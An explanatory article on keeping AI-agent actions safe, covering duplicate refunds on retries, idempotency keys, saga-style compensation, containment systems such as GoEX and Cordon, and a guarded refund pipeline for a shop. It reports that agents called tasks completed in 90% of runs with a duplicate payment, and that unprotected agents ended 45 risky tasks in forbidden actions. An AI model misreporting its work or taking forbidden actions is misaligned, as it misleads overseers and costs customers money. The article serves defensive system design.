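If the payment service doesn't respond, the shop can't tell whether the refund went through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that looking up the refund before resending the request isn't always enough. If the request never arrived, the program must eventually resend it so that the customer gets paid. But if the request arrived and the service is slow to process it, every lookup before it is processed gives the same result as if it had never arrived. The program therefore resends the request in this case too, and the customer gets two refunds. Waiting longer helps only if the longest possible delay is known.

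An idempotency key is an identifier that stops a payment service from paying the same refund twice, as long as every retry carries the same key. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company saves the first result and returns it for later requests with the same key. It returns an error if the amount or another detail has changed.

Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs with deliberate faults in simulated services. When only the confirmation was lost, the leading models looked up the result, and they repeated an action in only 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56%. In a test with widely varying delays, waiting an hour before the lookup still left duplicates in 16% of runs. Providing keys for every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%, because the agents almost always used them.

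When ordinary retry software automatically repeated failed requests without keys, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The agents' reports didn't help catch the duplicates, because in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry. Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in agents that return to a saved checkpoint after a crash. The restored agent wrote a new reference number for a bank transfer, so the bank treated the transfer as a new payment. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

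The harness should therefore create the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it from the agent's identity, the type and content of the action, and the time period. A late retry could fall into the next time period and get a different key, so the order number and item would make a better key for the shop, as in `refund-48213-item-1`. The shop still needs its own record of refunds, because Stripe's keys can expire after 24 hours.

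### Compensating actions, from sagas to Cordon

Some actions have no exact reverse, but another action can offset them. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described the saga, a long job split into steps, each with a compensating action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) and *POLAR* (2026) both trace current designs for agents back to it. If steps T1 to T4 succeed and T5 fails, the program runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

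C4, C3, C2, C1.

If the shop reserves a replacement lamp, books a courier and then fails to print the label, it should cancel the courier before it releases the lamp. If it releases the lamp first, it might sell the lamp to someone else while the courier is still due to collect it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that recovery steps in the wrong order can cause new side effects.

Compensation doesn't erase what happened. If the shop charges a customer twice and refunds one payment, the customer has still gone without the money for a while. The shop also loses the processing fee, which Stripe doesn't return, according to its *Refund and cancel payments*.

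GoEX was an early system for undoing a model's actions. Patil and colleagues argued that people can often judge a result more easily than the code that would produce it, so GoEX runs the action first, then lets the user keep or undo it. For requests to outside services, a model can write the reverse action, and GoEX records whether it worked, so the model may get each new kind of reversal wrong once. Developers who need certainty can write the reversals themselves.

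GoEX can also leave a database change uncommitted until the user accepts it. This guarantees that the user can reverse the change, but it slows the database and can keep other users waiting. When an action can't be reversed, GoEX limits which services it can reach.

Later systems plan for recovery in different ways. *POLAR* describes SagaLLM, which prepares compensating actions before the work begins, and STRATUS, in which a separate agent lists completed actions and reverses them. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's conversation and files together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the next one.

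Cordon delays outside effects to try to avoid the need for compensation. While the agent works, its file changes go to a separate copy, and its emails and requests wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the whole task, including which data went into each message, and either releases everything or discards it. It can therefore stop a message that contains a secret from an earlier step, even if each step looked harmless.

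Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, all 45 ended in a forbidden action. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the tasks around the kind of risk Cordon is designed to catch and used only one model, so the perfect score probably overstates how well Cordon would do on other tasks or with other models.

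### What cannot be undone

Once an email is sent, Cordon can only record it and help with the consequences. The shop can send a correction, but the customer has already read the first message. Leaked data is worse, because restoring the owner's copy from a backup doesn't remove the copies other people have. PocketOS got its database back, but its customers had already spent a Saturday without their bookings.

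Refunds are nearly as final. According to Stripe's *Cancel a refund*, a program can cancel a refund only while it is waiting for the customer to do something, such as provide bank details. Staff can cancel card refunds in the dashboard, but only for a very short time, according to Stripe's *Canceling a refund*. A shop that wants time to reconsider therefore has to wait before sending the refund.

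### A safe version of the refund pipeline

Suppose the shop pays about 300 refunds a day with an average value of 40 euros, or 12,000 euros in total. It could set these limits in ordinary code:

| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| Amount | The price paid for the item, less earlier refunds |
| Destination | The card used for the purchase |
| Refund without an employee's approval | Up to 200 euros |
| Automatic refunds to one customer | Two in 30 days |
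| All refunds together | 15,000 euros and 400 payments a day |
| Holding time before payment | 24 hours, not counting days when nobody is on duty |

Limits on the amount and destination of a refund are standard practice. Stanford, for example, tells its merchants to refund the original card where possible and never to refund more than the original payment.

The pipeline starts with a model that has no tools. It reads one email and returns the order number, the reason, the requested remedy and the words that support them. It can return `null` for anything the email doesn't contain. The program checks the record against the schema and looks for the quoted words in the email.

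A second program looks up the order through an account that can only read the database. It checks that the order belongs to the sender, that the shop hasn't already refunded the item, and that the return deadline hasn't passed. For damaged goods, it also checks that the customer has sent a photograph. It takes the refund amount from the database. A refund of up to 200 euros then goes into a queue, and a larger one goes to an employee first.

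After 24 hours, a payment program takes the refund from the queue. Only this program has the payment key, which permits refunds and nothing else. It checks all the limits again and sends the request with the idempotency key. It emails the customer a fixed confirmation only after the payment service reports success. For the cracked lamp, the last log entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "idempotency_key": "refund-48213-item-1",
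  "email_id": "m-90417",
  "reason": "damaged",
  "reason_quote": "arrived cracked",
  "amount": 39.90,
  "amount_source": "order database",
  "checks_passed": ["owner", "item", "deadline", "photo", "limits"],
  "held_until": "2026-12-08T10:00",
  "status": "succeeded"
}
```

The programs can add entries to the log but can't change or delete them, and no model can write to the log. A copy goes to a separate account, so a mistake like the one at PocketOS couldn't delete both the log and the copy.

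When a check fails, the safe default is to pay nothing and keep the evidence:

| Problem | What the pipeline does |
|---|---|
| The record is invalid or incomplete | Asks the model once more, then sends the email to an employee |
| The order number is missing | Asks the customer for it with a fixed message |
| The order belongs to someone else, or a quotation isn't in the email | Sends the case to an employee |
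| The customer wants the money in a different account | Refuses and offers the original card |
| The refunds reach the daily cap | Stops all payments, keeps the queue and alerts a manager |
| The payment service doesn't answer | Retries with the same key for up to 12 hours, then alerts an employee |
| The payment service reports a failure | Alerts an employee, who confirms that no money has left before anyone creates a new key |
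| The database or the log is unavailable | Pays nothing until it is back |

The 12-hour limit ensures that every retry happens well before the key expires. The employee has to handle reported failures because, as Stripe's *Advanced error handling* explains, the saved error comes back each time the program reuses the key. If a refund is pending, which can happen when the shop's balance is too low, the program waits and doesn't send another.

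The design makes honest customers wait an extra day, and it will still pay someone who sends a convincing photograph of a different broken lamp. But the delay lets the employee who reads 20 random cases a day check them before the shop pays the refunds. Suppose a fault makes 2% of refunds wrong by their full value, which costs the shop 240 euros a day. A wrong refund then appears in the sample about every third day. If the employee recognises it and stops the queue, the shop loses about 480 euros on average before it finds the fault. If the employee read the same sample after payment, the shop would lose about 720 euros.
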